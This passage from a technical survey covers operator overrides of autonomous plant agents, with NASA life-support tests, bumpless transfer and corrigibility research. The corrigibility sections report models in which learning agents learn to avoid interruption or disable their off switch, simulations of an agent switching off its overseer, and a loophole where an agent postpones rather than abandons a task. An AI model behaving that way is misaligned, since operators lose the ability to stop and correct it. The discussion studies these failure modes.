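5. Resume, replan or ask. Plans that the change doesn't affect can resume. The agent could make a new plan for 80 percent flow, but a failing pump would also explain the low reading, so it should ask the operator about the bypass first.

How much the agent should re-read depends on how much work each reading takes. A robot may have to move a camera to take a reading, so Kortenkamp and colleagues' agent checks only the states that the manual work is likely to have affected. After a grasp, for example, it checks all of the robot's manipulators. In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues first used periodic camera scans of the work area, then replaced them because scans can be slow and resource-intensive.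 Their robot instead looks for an item when about to use it, if the stored location is old or an operation has just failed.

A refinery agent can easily read a thousand values from the distributed control system, so it might as well read them all. It will still miss changes to equipment without sensors, like the bypass.

In a long procedure, the agent also has to find its place. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, use a rule that could help with this. Their software follows written procedures for the International Space Station, and they tested it on a simulation of the station's power system. Leaving aside the order in which the procedure links its steps, the software treats a step $s$ as current if

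$$\text{Pre}(s) \;\wedge\; \text{Start}(s) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{End}(s)$$

which means that the conditions for starting the step hold but the conditions that mark its completion do not. If an operator has done steps 3 to 5 by hand, their end conditions should now be true, and the agent can pick up at step 6.

The rule works only if someone has written the conditions down. Schreckenghost and colleagues found that existing procedures often omit these conditions because people learn them in flight training. The rule also doesn't help with a step that leaves no trace in the data, such as asking a field operator whether a seal is leaking.

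In their 1997 robot paper, Kortenkamp and colleagues require the agent to accept new beliefs from the person when control changes hands, to cover changes that no sensor can detect. The person may not know what the agent needs to be told, so they recommend showing the person what the agent currently believes. They also suggest using the success conditions of the manual steps to decide what to ask.

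The agent may still resume a plan that no longer fits the situation. 3T's designers prepared for this with "cognizant failure", the principle that each tier detects its own failures. A skill reports to the sequencer when it loses a state it was supposed to maintain. The sequencer then tries other methods and, if they all fail, puts the equipment into a safe state, while the planner can look for a different plan.

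### Returning a control loop without a jump

A basic control loop also has to catch up after a manual period, and here there is an exact solution. Bumpless transfer is a return from manual to automatic control that causes no jump in the controller's output. Many loops use only the proportional and integral terms, so their output is

$$u = b + K e + I$$

where $b$ is the normal output, $K$ is the gain, $e$ is again the error and $I$ is the integral term. While an operator sets the output by hand, this formula isn't in use, and its result can drift away from the operator's value. Vyas and Mercangöz use the standard remedy in their simulated chemical plant. At the moment of handover, the controller sets $I$ so that the formula gives the manual output:

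$$I = u_{\text{manual}} - b - K e$$

Their reactor temperature loop has a gain of 0.03 per kelvin and a normal heating level of 0.61. Suppose an operator has reduced the heating to 0.50 and the reactor is 2 K below its setpoint. Then

$$I = 0.50 - 0.61 - (0.03 \times 2) = -0.17$$

$$u = 0.61 + 0.06 - 0.17 = 0.50$$

and the heating stays where the operator left it. If the controller had started with $I = 0$ instead, the output would have jumped to 0.67, a third above the operator's value.

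Letting the integral run during the manual period could be even worse. This loop has an integral time of 0.12 hours, so a steady error of 2 K adds about 0.0083 to $I$ every minute. Starting from zero, $I$ would reach 0.25 after half an hour, and the output would jump to 0.92 at handover.

Bumpless transfer prevents the jump, but it doesn't preserve the operator's decision. The reactor is still 2 K below its setpoint, so the controller starts increasing the heating after the handover. If the error stayed at 2 K, the output would climb from 0.50 to 0.67 in about twenty minutes. An operator who reduced the heating to run the reactor cooler also needs to lower the setpoint by 2 K. The error at handover is then zero, the controller sets $I$ to −0.11, and the output stays at 0.50 until the temperature changes. An agent that supervises the loop could lower the setpoint, but only if it has found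 out why the operator reduced the heating.

### Operator hours in NASA's life-support tests

In 1997, four people lived in a sealed habitat at Johnson Space Center for 91 days. Wheat growing in a separate chamber made enough oxygen for one of them, and conventional equipment supplied the other three. From 6 October to 19 December, a 3T agent moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the habitat, the wheat chamber, an airlock, storage tanks and an incinerator for solid waste.

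In *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues report how much time this took at the control console. Earlier tests had needed two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. With the agent, routine operation took six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. The incinerator ran every four days during parts of the test, and crops were planted every 16 to 24 days. That works out at roughly 18 to 20 hours a week when the incinerator was in use and seven to nine when it was not. The earlier tests used different equipment, so the comparison is rough, but the reduction is too large for the equipment to explain all of it.

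Operators still had to intervene. Schreckenghost, in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, lists four kinds of situation in which they did so during the habitat test:

- events that the agent could not control, and operations that were new;
- missing instruments;
- safety;
- tactics that the operators preferred to the agent's.

Operators could suspend a single procedure or stop the agent from commanding a whole subsystem. For example, they suspended carbon dioxide injection into the plant chamber when people were inside. The monitoring software ran separately from the control software, so it kept giving warnings in manual mode.

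The test also showed that the agent had to report more about itself. Schreckenghost and her colleagues were adding a fourth layer to 3T, called the interaction layer. It collects information from the other tiers and shows each control action with its intended effect. Operators can use it to review what the agent did while nobody was watching, run a task by hand, or correct the sequencer's record of the plant's state when the sensors miss a change.

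The water recovery test ran from January 2001 to April 2002. Four subsystems treated waste water in sequence to make it drinkable, and the agent managed about 200 sensors and actuators. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that the control software was operating 98.75 percent of the time over the twelve months from spring 2001, which means it was not operating for about four and a half days.

Martin and colleagues describe the system as running unattended. Nobody had to sit at a console, but one engineer was on duty each week and went to the laboratory when there was a problem. The engineer also checked the system remotely three or four times a day, including weekends, which is more than a thousand checks a year. Schreckenghost and colleagues call the interventions in both tests infrequent but give no count, so readers can't tell how often the agent needed help.

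The water test is good evidence that a 3T agent can run for a long time with little supervision, at least on slow equipment. A delay of several minutes in confirming a pump command was acceptable there, but might not be in a cracking unit. No crew lived on the recycled water during the test. According to Bonasso and colleagues, the test engineers did most of the top-level control, so the results are better evidence about the sequencer and the skills than about the planner.

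### What went wrong in the tests

Some of the problems were ordinary ones, such as computers breaking down, a network that sometimes performed badly, and faults in the data from the equipment. These faults matter for overrides because if the data stops, the agent can neither control the process nor follow and check what an operator is doing manually.

The biology was harder to predict. Microbes clogged the water processor's tubes, and someone had to clear them by hand. In the habitat test, some wheat died when nutrients leached away, so the team planted extra crops and adjusted the nutrient balance manually. Engineers also had to tune the control strategies throughout both tests by suspending the automatic strategy and entering revised actions themselves.

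The arrangements for keeping people informed were poor. The habitat software sounded alarms in the control room, but neither test had software to notify people working elsewhere, who had to interrupt their work to check on the system. During the water test, the engineers told each other about manual actions by phone and email.

After the water test, Martin and colleagues built software to coordinate manual work on the recycler. The clogged tubes show why the agent may have to prepare for an override. The agent regularly clears some of the microbial film with a sharp burst of air, but eventually a person has to clean the tubes manually. This work could push the tube pressures outside their normal range, which would cause the agent to shut equipment down. The software therefore makes sure that water is flowing, suspends those automatic shutdowns, and tells the person when the system is ready.

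While one person has permission to work on a subsystem, the software will not give anyone else permission to work on that subsystem or on the whole recycler. Martin and colleagues admit that the software can't enforce this, since anyone could walk up to the equipment and switch off a pump.

When the operator finishes, the agent must find out what the operator changed and reverse its own preparations, such as by re-enabling the shutdowns it suspended. If two manual jobs are under way, reversing every change made for the first could remove a setting that the second still needs. Martin and colleagues had preliminary algorithms for deciding which changes to undo, but they were still working out what state the system should return to.

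## What a learning agent makes of being interrupted

AEGIS and 3T choose from libraries of plans that engineers wrote, and an override doesn't change those libraries. A reinforcement learning agent instead tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) to collect more reward over time. An override changes the rewards the agent collects, so the agent may learn something the operator didn't intend to teach.

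*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. If we treat each trip as a single choice, the average reward for going outside is 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from carrying in boxes.

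A robot that could disable its stop button would have a similar reason to do so. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that an agent can instead have an incentive to switch itself off, if shutdown gives a return of zero and the agent expects a negative return from continuing.

Another of Orseau and Armstrong's examples has two states. In state 1, action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action *a* earns 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, *a* also earns 1, but an operator may interrupt by forcing the agent to take *b*, which earns nothing there. Each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier.

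- Always taking *a*, with no interruptions, is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$.
- Staying in state 1 with *b* is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.
- If the operator interrupts half the time in state 2, always trying to take *a* is worth at most $1 + (0.5 \times 0.5) + 0.5 = 1.75$, even if no interruptions follow.

The agent now does best by staying in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. This can mislead anyone monitoring it, because a log with no overrides looks like a sign that the agent is working well.

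### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution starts with how the agent represents the interruption. The stop signal makes the agent follow a different policy for a while, such as standing still, so the interruption isn't a feature of the task. If $h$ is everything that has happened so far, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

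Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the interruption policy. $I(h)$ indicates whether to interrupt, for instance because the operator has pressed a button, and $\theta_t$ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect.

A policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

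$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big(V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t\big) = 0 \quad \text{almost surely}$$

$V^{*}_t$ is the value of acting optimally from time $t$, and $V^{\pi}_t$ is the value of following $\pi$. Both assume no further interruptions but start from the history that the interrupted agent actually produced. Whatever the past interruptions, the agent eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. A weaker version requires only that the average gap between the two values goes to zero.

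Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of how much long-run reward to expect from each action in each state. After each step, they move one entry towards a target. If $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor (0.5 in the example), the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

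Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa uses the action that it really takes.

Suppose the agent takes *a* in state 1, earns 1 and reaches state 2, where the operator forces it to take *b*. Its current value estimates in state 2 are 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*. The Q-learning target is $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, the same as without the interruption. The Sarsa target is $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, which is below the 1.8 from staying in state 1, so repeated interruptions steer a Sarsa agent away from state 2. The Q-learning agent also learns that *b* earns nothing in state 2, which is true and harmless.

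Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa also meets the definition with a small correction, which they call Safe Sarsa. When the agent computes its target, it draws the next action from its own policy instead of using the action the operator forced on it.

### The conditions on the proof

The proof for Q-learning assumes bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, while increasingly choosing the action that looks best. A refinery fails the reachability condition in the cases that matter most, since a unit that has exploded doesn't return to normal operation.

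Some interruptions have to fail because the agent must keep trying every action. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions sets the probability that a stop command works to $\theta = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the state and $c'$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c' = 1$, the agent would ignore one stop command in ten in a state it has visited 100 times, and one in a hundred after 10,000 visits. A smaller $c'$ makes these failures rarer but slows exploration. Plant operators would want the stop to work every time, but the proof does not cover that case if the stop always blocks the same action.

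The result also depends on recording interruptions correctly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that Q-learning is safe when the operator overrides the agent's action rather than freezing the agent in place. Suppose a learning agent requests the normal feed rate and an interlock cuts the feed to zero. If the agent records its action as "zero feed", the interlock is an override in this sense. If it records "normal feed", the lost production looks like the plant's response to that request, and even a Q-learning agent may learn to avoid the situation. So the agent has to log both the command it sent and the one that reached the equipment.

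Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker property for an idealised agent, which nobody could build, in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They leave open whether every learning method can be fixed as easily as Sarsa. Scheduled interruptions are another open problem. If an operator stops the agent at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand without resisting the interruption, but it can't do that if it acts as if nobody will interrupt it.

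The biggest limitation for a plant is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward function is already correct. If it is, the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption and should learn as if it hadn't happened. But operators often intervene because the agent is wrong, and an agent unaffected by overrides would propose the same bad pump start the next day.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the opposite assumption, that the agent doesn't know exactly what the person wants and that the person's decision is evidence about it. The agent's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, and it has three choices. It can act without asking, which is worth an unknown amount $U$ to the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the person approve it or switch the agent off.

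A rational person who knows $U$ approves the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so deferring is worth $E[\max(U, 0)]$. Without deferring, the agent can get only $\max(E[U], 0)$, which is never more than deferring is worth. If the agent thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

Take the auxiliary blower that mechanics may have left open. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the blower is ready, in which case starting it is worth +10, and a probability of 0.2 that it isn't, in which case starting it is worth −20. Starting it without asking is worth

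$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$$

An operator who always knows the blower's condition would stop only the bad starts, so deferring is worth 8. If the operator instead gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the blower's condition, deferring is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1 - e) - 0.2 \times 20 \times e = 8 - 12e$$

This is more than 4 when $e$ is below one third. If the operator answers at random ($e = 0.5$), deferring is worth only 2, so the agent would do better to start the blower itself.

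The limit on $e$ depends heavily on how sure the agent is. If $p$ is the probability that it gives to the blower being ready, and $p$ is high enough that it would otherwise start the blower, deferring pays when

$$e < \frac{2(1-p)}{2-p}$$

| Agent's probability that the blower is ready | Value of acting alone | Deferring pays if the operator's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 33% |
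| 0.95 | 8.50 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.70 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.2% |

An agent that is certain has no reason to defer to an operator who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes, for several models of an imperfect person, that an agent without uncertainty disables its off switch.

The probabilities in the table are the agent's own estimates, and they may be wrong. Suppose the blower is ready 80 percent of the time, but the agent believes it is ready 99 percent of the time. If the operator is wrong 5 percent of the time, the agent acts alone and gets 4 on average, when deferring would have given 7.4. Making the agent less confident helps only up to a point, because an agent that is unsure about everything can't pick out actions worth proposing. In their simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent was most valuable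 when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

The paper's model of human error is more favorable than a constant $e$, because it makes people least likely to err when the stakes are high. In an alarm flood, operators may well be most likely to err when the stakes are high. The game also includes no penalty for asking the operator. At $p = 0.99$, even a perfect operator adds only 0.2 to the value of acting alone, so a short delay could cancel the benefit.

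### Objections and replies

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the agent may have the wrong idea of what it is uncertain about. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine pursues a person's goals while learning what they are. In Carey's example, there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has put a sign error in the reward function. If there is an error, it matters half of the time, and the agent then ignores a shutdown instruction and causes a loss of 50. The expected loss is therefore 2.5, but the person can gain at most 2 in any other case, so no strategy for giving instructions yields a net gain.

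If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey shutdown instructions, the person can gain 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the faulty agent can find a route around the point where the button works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and that the rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove or avoid it.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* summarises the common reply that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. This is true, but a stop button exists for cases where someone has made such a mistake. Refineries already partly follow Carey's advice by keeping the safety instrumented system separate from the software it protects against.

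*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) focuses on the person's errors. For example, an assistant might believe that booking a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking then has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if the user never misstates her preference. An error rate of about 1.2 percent is enough to make asking no better than booking. The more confident the assistant is that the user wants the booking, the smaller that error rate becomes.

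One reply is that the agent is right not to defer in such a case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Neth accepts that the agent is rational given its prior beliefs, but points out that those beliefs may be strange. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify the reward function correctly. If deference depends on the agent's prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which is probably just as hard.

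Another reply is that failures to defer might be rare. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people misstate their preferences often enough that nobody should assume failures are rare. Neth also questions whether real agents would always value the information, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid evidence that could mislead it.

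Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. In their example, a user wants to delete some files with a piece of code. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

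| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So under the best joint strategy, the agent bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time. A refinery is more like this game than the original one, because the agent reads a thousand sensors and the operator hears from the people in the field.

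Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer, at no loss, to a rational person who knows everything it knows or to whom it can communicate everything it has observed. But in some of their games, giving the person a little more information, or letting the person and the agent exchange a limited message, makes the agent defer less often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the agent can learn about $U$ from another source, it may disable its off switch, gather that information and then decide.

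Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* responds by no longer making deference depend on its expected benefit. The agent has five separate objectives and ranks deferring to people and preserving their access to the switch above task reward, so no amount of task reward can outweigh them. Nayebi claims to prove that this works in Garber and colleagues' game. In the file deletion example, the agent would give up the extra 0.75 to keep the user in charge. AEGIS makes the same trade when it waits for authorization, whatever it thinks of the operator's judgment. The trade seems worthwhile for irreversible actions.

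### What a refusal tells the agent

The off-switch game suggests how an agent could learn from an override. Suppose the operator refuses the blower start and is wrong 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the blower isn't ready rises from 0.2 to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

and starting it is now worth about −10.8, so the agent has a good reason to stop proposing it. With an error rate of 40 percent, the probability rises only to 0.27 and the start is still worth +1.8. An agent free to ignore the refusal would go ahead. This is the distinction Neth draws between deferring and merely listening.

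The calculation assumes that a refusal can mean only one thing. In a control room, the operator may refuse because the blower is open, because reducing the feed would be better, or because someone needs two more minutes to get clear. An agent that attributes every refusal to the blower's condition will still distrust the blower after mechanics repair it. Silence is harder to interpret, since an operator who lets an action go ahead may approve of it or may be looking at another screen.

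Carey discusses an earlier proposal for testing whether the agent understands the operator at all. The agent follows the operator's instructions for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted them. If not, the agent defers permanently. The test catches many errors, but Carey shows that it misses some. For example, if the agent's software treats two different actions as the same one, the agent will predict the operator's choices perfectly but carry out the wrong action every time.

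An operator who corrects an agent gives it more information than one who only stops it, and there is slight evidence that this difference also affects the agent's incentive to get rid of the operator. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a "child" agent whose "mother" either stops it or corrects it, and which can switch her off to end the interruptions. In one setting, the child often switched her off in all five runs of every version with stopping, while in the versions with correction the probability rounded to zero. Correction alone is not a safeguard, because the effect depended on the reward for care keeping pace with the child's own reward.

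### Helping the operator decide when to take over

Operators also have to learn about the agent. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, study an agent that has finished learning and an operator who can suspend it. At each step, the operator sees the current state and may take over for $h$ steps at a cost $c$. In the simplest case, where there will be no other takeovers, the operator should do so if

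$$V^{\text{takeover}}_h(s) - V^{\text{agent}}(s) > c$$

The first term is the expected reward if the operator acts for $h$ steps and then hands back control, and the second is the expected reward if the agent carries on. If a takeover carries a penalty of 3, it is worthwhile when the difference between the terms is 5 but not when it is 2. An operator who can't predict the agent will misjudge this difference, and so will take over too rarely or unnecessarily.

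Explaining every decision as it happens may be too slow for this, so Menkes and colleagues show people a summary beforehand, made up of a few recorded episodes of the agent at work. They propose three ways to score a summary. One measures how far it reduces uncertainty about the value of the agent's actions, and another how accurately it reproduces those values. The third trains a simple classifier on the summary alone and tests how well it predicts the agent's actions elsewhere:

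$$\text{Score}(S) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tilde{D}} \log P_{f}(a \mid s)$$

where $f$ is the classifier trained on summary $S$ and $\tilde{D}$ is a set of recorded steps that it hasn't seen. A genetic algorithm searches for the episodes that give the best score.

Only the third score was tested with people making takeover decisions. The agent drove a simulated car well in three lanes of a four-lane highway, but in the leftmost lane it could only accelerate or only brake. Each participant watched a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score, then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose which scene they would rather take over in. Only five pairs had a right answer, and participants who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on those (160 participants, p = 0.02).

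This is modest evidence that a well-chosen summary helps people find an agent's weak spot. It doesn't show that summaries reduce needless takeovers, which was part of the motivation. Participants had to pick one scene from every pair, so someone inclined to take over constantly could have scored as well as someone with good judgment. Nobody drove or incurred the cost $c$. The study also had no group that saw no summary, so it can't show that even the better summary is better than no summary.

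In an earlier pilot, people tried to pick out the summarized agent from several others. If the summary contained a collision, participants tended to match it with an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. Similarly, if a refinery trained its operators on recordings of the agent's worst upsets, they might come to expect upsets too often and take over more than they needed to.

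## How an agent accepts operator advice

An agent can learn little when an operator refuses an action without explanation, because it has to guess the reason. An operator who gives advice supplies the reason, or a rule for the future, and still leaves the action to the agent. Advice in a control room comes in four kinds, and each changes a different part of the agent. The table lists examples of what an operator might say after a duty pump has failed.

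| Kind of advice | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the sensors miss | "Mechanics still have the coupling off the standby pump." | The agent's beliefs |
| A changed objective | "We're shutting down tonight, so don't try to get back to full rate." | Its goals |
| A preference among methods | "Cut the feed before you start another pump." | Its choice among applicable plans |
| A rule about when to ask | "Check with me before you start anything that's been in maintenance." | The check for authorization before a plan runs |

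A fact has the widest effect, since any plan in the library may have a context condition that depends on it. Once the agent records that the standby pump has no coupling, every plan that needs the pump stops being applicable, including plans the operator doesn't know about. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, wanted refinery automation to take advice in this form. In their example, an operator reports "We are losing combustion air (reason unknown)" and the automation works out the consequences. A basic control loop can't take in such a fact, so operators sometimes have to work around this by entering a false setpoint. AEGIS is designed to accept facts from operators, and Musliner and Krebsbach list human observations among the inputs to its state estimator.

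An operator who knows a relevant fact should usually state it instead of only giving an instruction. If the operator knows about the coupling but says only "cut the feed first", the agent may still try the broken pump when cutting the feed doesn't help. Once the agent has been told, the next reading could overwrite what the operator said, because the distributed control system may still list the pump as available. One way to prevent this is to store the source of each belief and keep the operator's version until the operator withdraws it or a better measurement contradicts it.

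Some designs accept only some of these kinds of advice. *Involving the Human User in the Control Architecture of an Autonomous Agent* describes a robot whose user supplies facts by helping to resolve ambiguous observations, and preferences by choosing the preferred recovery plan when something unexpected happens. Karen Myers and David Morley at SRI International, where PRS began, concentrated on preferences and on rules about when the agent should ask.

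### Three decisions and three kinds of rule

Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, start from the decisions that a belief-desire-intention agent makes as it runs:

1. whether to respond to a new goal or event;
2. which of the applicable plans to use;
3. which values to give the variables in that plan.

When a pump starts to fail, for example, the agent decides whether the drop in flow deserves a response, whether to start the standby pump or cut the feed, and, if it cuts the feed, to what rate. Myers and Morley define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it may make these decisions on its own initiative. Their framework, called Taskable Reactive Agent Communities (TRAC), lets a human supervisor influence the decisions with three kinds of rule:

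- A permission requirement says when the agent must get approval before it acts: "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3."
- A consultation requirement passes a class of decisions to the supervisor: "Consult when selecting locations for staging bases."
- A strategy preference recommends how to do a task. One such rule begins "Respond to medical emergencies involving more than 10 people" and applies when the emergency's severity exceeds the priority of the agent's current task.

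A consultation requirement demands more of the supervisor than a permission requirement, because the supervisor has to supply the answer ("Which pump should I start?") instead of approving or rejecting the agent's ("May I start pump B?"). Permission is quicker to give during an alarm flood, but also easier to give without thinking.

TRAC assumes that the agent's plan library already covers every task, so the agent could do the whole job alone. The supervisor's rules only adapt the agent's behavior and can't fill a gap in the library. Myers and Morley considered letting supervisors define new behaviors while the agents run, but warned that this would need careful control to avoid creating incorrect or dangerous ones. The same caution makes sense in a refinery, where people check written procedures before relying on them.

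### Features and roles

A supervisor who wants to influence the choice of plan needs a way to refer to plans. The plans' internal names are no use to someone who hasn't read the code, and a rule that lists plans by name goes out of date whenever an engineer adds a plan. Myers and Morley solve this by having engineers label the plans with features and roles.

A feature is an attribute that distinguishes a plan from others for the same task. Two plans for finding a route may have the same trigger and conditions, but one is "optimal" and "slow" while the other is "heuristic" and "fast". A role names an object's function in a plan. The route plan's code may contain variables called location.1 and location.2, and the roles let a supervisor refer to them as the start and the destination.

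Together these describe a whole class of plans at once. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, define an "activity specification" as

$$\alpha = \langle F^{+},\, F^{-},\, R,\, \varphi \rangle$$

where $F^{+}$ is the set of features a plan must have, $F^{-}$ the set it must not have, $R$ a set of roles, and $\varphi$ a condition on whatever fills those roles. One of their examples picks out every plan that has the feature "survey" but not "heuristic", and whose start and destination are in the same sector.

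A strategy preference pairs such a specification with a context, $\kappa$, that defines when the rule applies. The context can refer to the agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it is carrying out. A supervisor can therefore write a rule that applies only to surveys a particular manager requested, or only while the agent is in radio contact.

The labels also limit what an operator can express. If no engineer has labeled the plans that put a pump under heavy load, an operator can't ask the agent to avoid them as a class. Someone has to predict which distinctions operators will care about, a difficulty plan libraries share.

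### The TIGER prototype

Myers and Morley tested these ideas in a program called TIGER (TRAC Intelligence Gathering and Emergency Response), built on PRS. TIGER helps respond to a simulated hurricane in Central America. Each truck and helicopter has its own agent, and another agent gets information from relief organizations and local officials. A coordinator agent matches tasks, such as surveying a bridge, to available vehicles. A vehicle can work on only one task at a time. Tasks have priorities and emergencies have severities, both on a scale from 0 to 10.

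An agent that receives a new task while busy can ignore it, register it for later or adopt it. It can combine this choice with abandoning its current task, postponing it or transferring it back to the coordinator. Engineers tagged the plans with these six actions as features, so supervisors can refer to the actions in rules.

Suppose a helicopter is surveying a bridge, a task with priority 4, when it learns of a medical emergency that affects 12 people and has severity 7. Since 12 is more than 10 and 7 is more than 4, the strategy preference quoted above recommends adopting the emergency as a new task. If the agent's chosen plan also abandons the survey, the agent must first ask the supervisor for permission, because the survey's priority is above 3. If the supervisor says no, the agent considers its next-highest-ranked plan, and continues down the ranking until it finds a permissible plan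 or has none left.

The next plan might postpone the survey instead of abandoning it. The agent needs permission only to abandon the survey, so it could then leave without asking again. The supervisor may have wanted this, or it may be a loophole, since an agent that keeps postponing the survey never completes it. How well a rule written in terms of features works depends on how well the supervisor remembers what the other features permit.

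TIGER carries out these checks with metalevel plans, which are plans about other plans. The shuttle agent used the same kind of plan to put suspect sensors first. Supervisors can also adjust how often the agents report and in how much detail. Myers and Morley say the prototype already demonstrates the value of this kind of direction, but their evidence is that the software works in a simulation. They don't measure how well supervisors choose rules or predict what the rules will do.

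### Two rules for a failing pump

For the refinery, suppose the duty pump is losing capacity and the agent has two applicable plans. Starting the standby pump has the feature "start equipment", with the pump as a role. Reducing the feed has the feature "cut production", with the new feed rate as a role. The operator has given the agent two rules:

- Permission requirement: ask before starting a pump that mechanics have worked on this week.
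- Strategy preference: while the flow is above 70 percent of normal, respond to pump trouble by cutting production.

In Myers and Morley's basic scheme, strategy preferences act as a filter. The agent first finds the applicable plans as usual. It then finds the rules whose context matches the current situation, and keeps only the plans that satisfy all of them:

$$P_{\text{allowed}} = \{\, p \in P_{\text{applicable}} : p \text{ satisfies } \alpha \text{ for every relevant rule } \langle \kappa, \alpha \rangle \,\}$$

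If the flow has dropped to 85 percent, the preference applies and removes the standby pump from the list, so the agent reduces the feed. It doesn't ask, because neither rule requires it to.

If the flow has dropped to 50 percent, the preference no longer applies and both plans pass the filter. The agent's ordinary policy is to protect production, so it chooses the standby pump. Mechanics had that pump open on Tuesday, so the permission requirement applies and the agent asks the operator for permission. If the operator refuses, the agent reduces the feed instead.

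The permission requirement works only if someone has entered Tuesday's maintenance job in a system the agent can read. Otherwise, the rule doesn't match and the agent starts the pump without asking. The operator, who remembers writing the rule, may assume the pump is fine because the agent didn't ask.

### Acting unless told otherwise

That silent start follows from TRAC's default, which Myers and Morley call permissive, under which agents act independently unless a rule requires otherwise. In AEGIS, by contrast, most procedures wait for approval unless an engineer has pre-authorized them. If someone forgets to write a rule, TIGER acts without asking, while AEGIS requests approval unnecessarily.

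Each default suits its setting. In TIGER's disaster, a human commander has too much going on to manage every vehicle, and a truck sent on a pointless survey trip can drive back. In a refinery, fewer wrong decisions are harmless. But if an agent asks about everything during an alarm flood, its operator may learn to approve everything, and the AEGIS default then provides less protection than it appears to.

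Although TIGER and AEGIS have different defaults, a supervisor could make TIGER behave much like AEGIS by writing one permission requirement that covers every action. TRAC's permission requirements are more precise than pre-authorization in AEGIS, which belongs to a procedure, because they can depend on the agent's beliefs, goals and current plans. The supervisor can also change them during the session. A plant could combine the two designs by making the agent, by default, ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse and take other actions without asking. Operators could then adjust both defaults with rules like those in TRAC.

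### When rules conflict

Strategy preferences can contradict each other, but permission requirements can't, because at most they make the agent ask the operator for permission. Myers and Morley (2002) distinguish several ways in which strategy preferences conflict.

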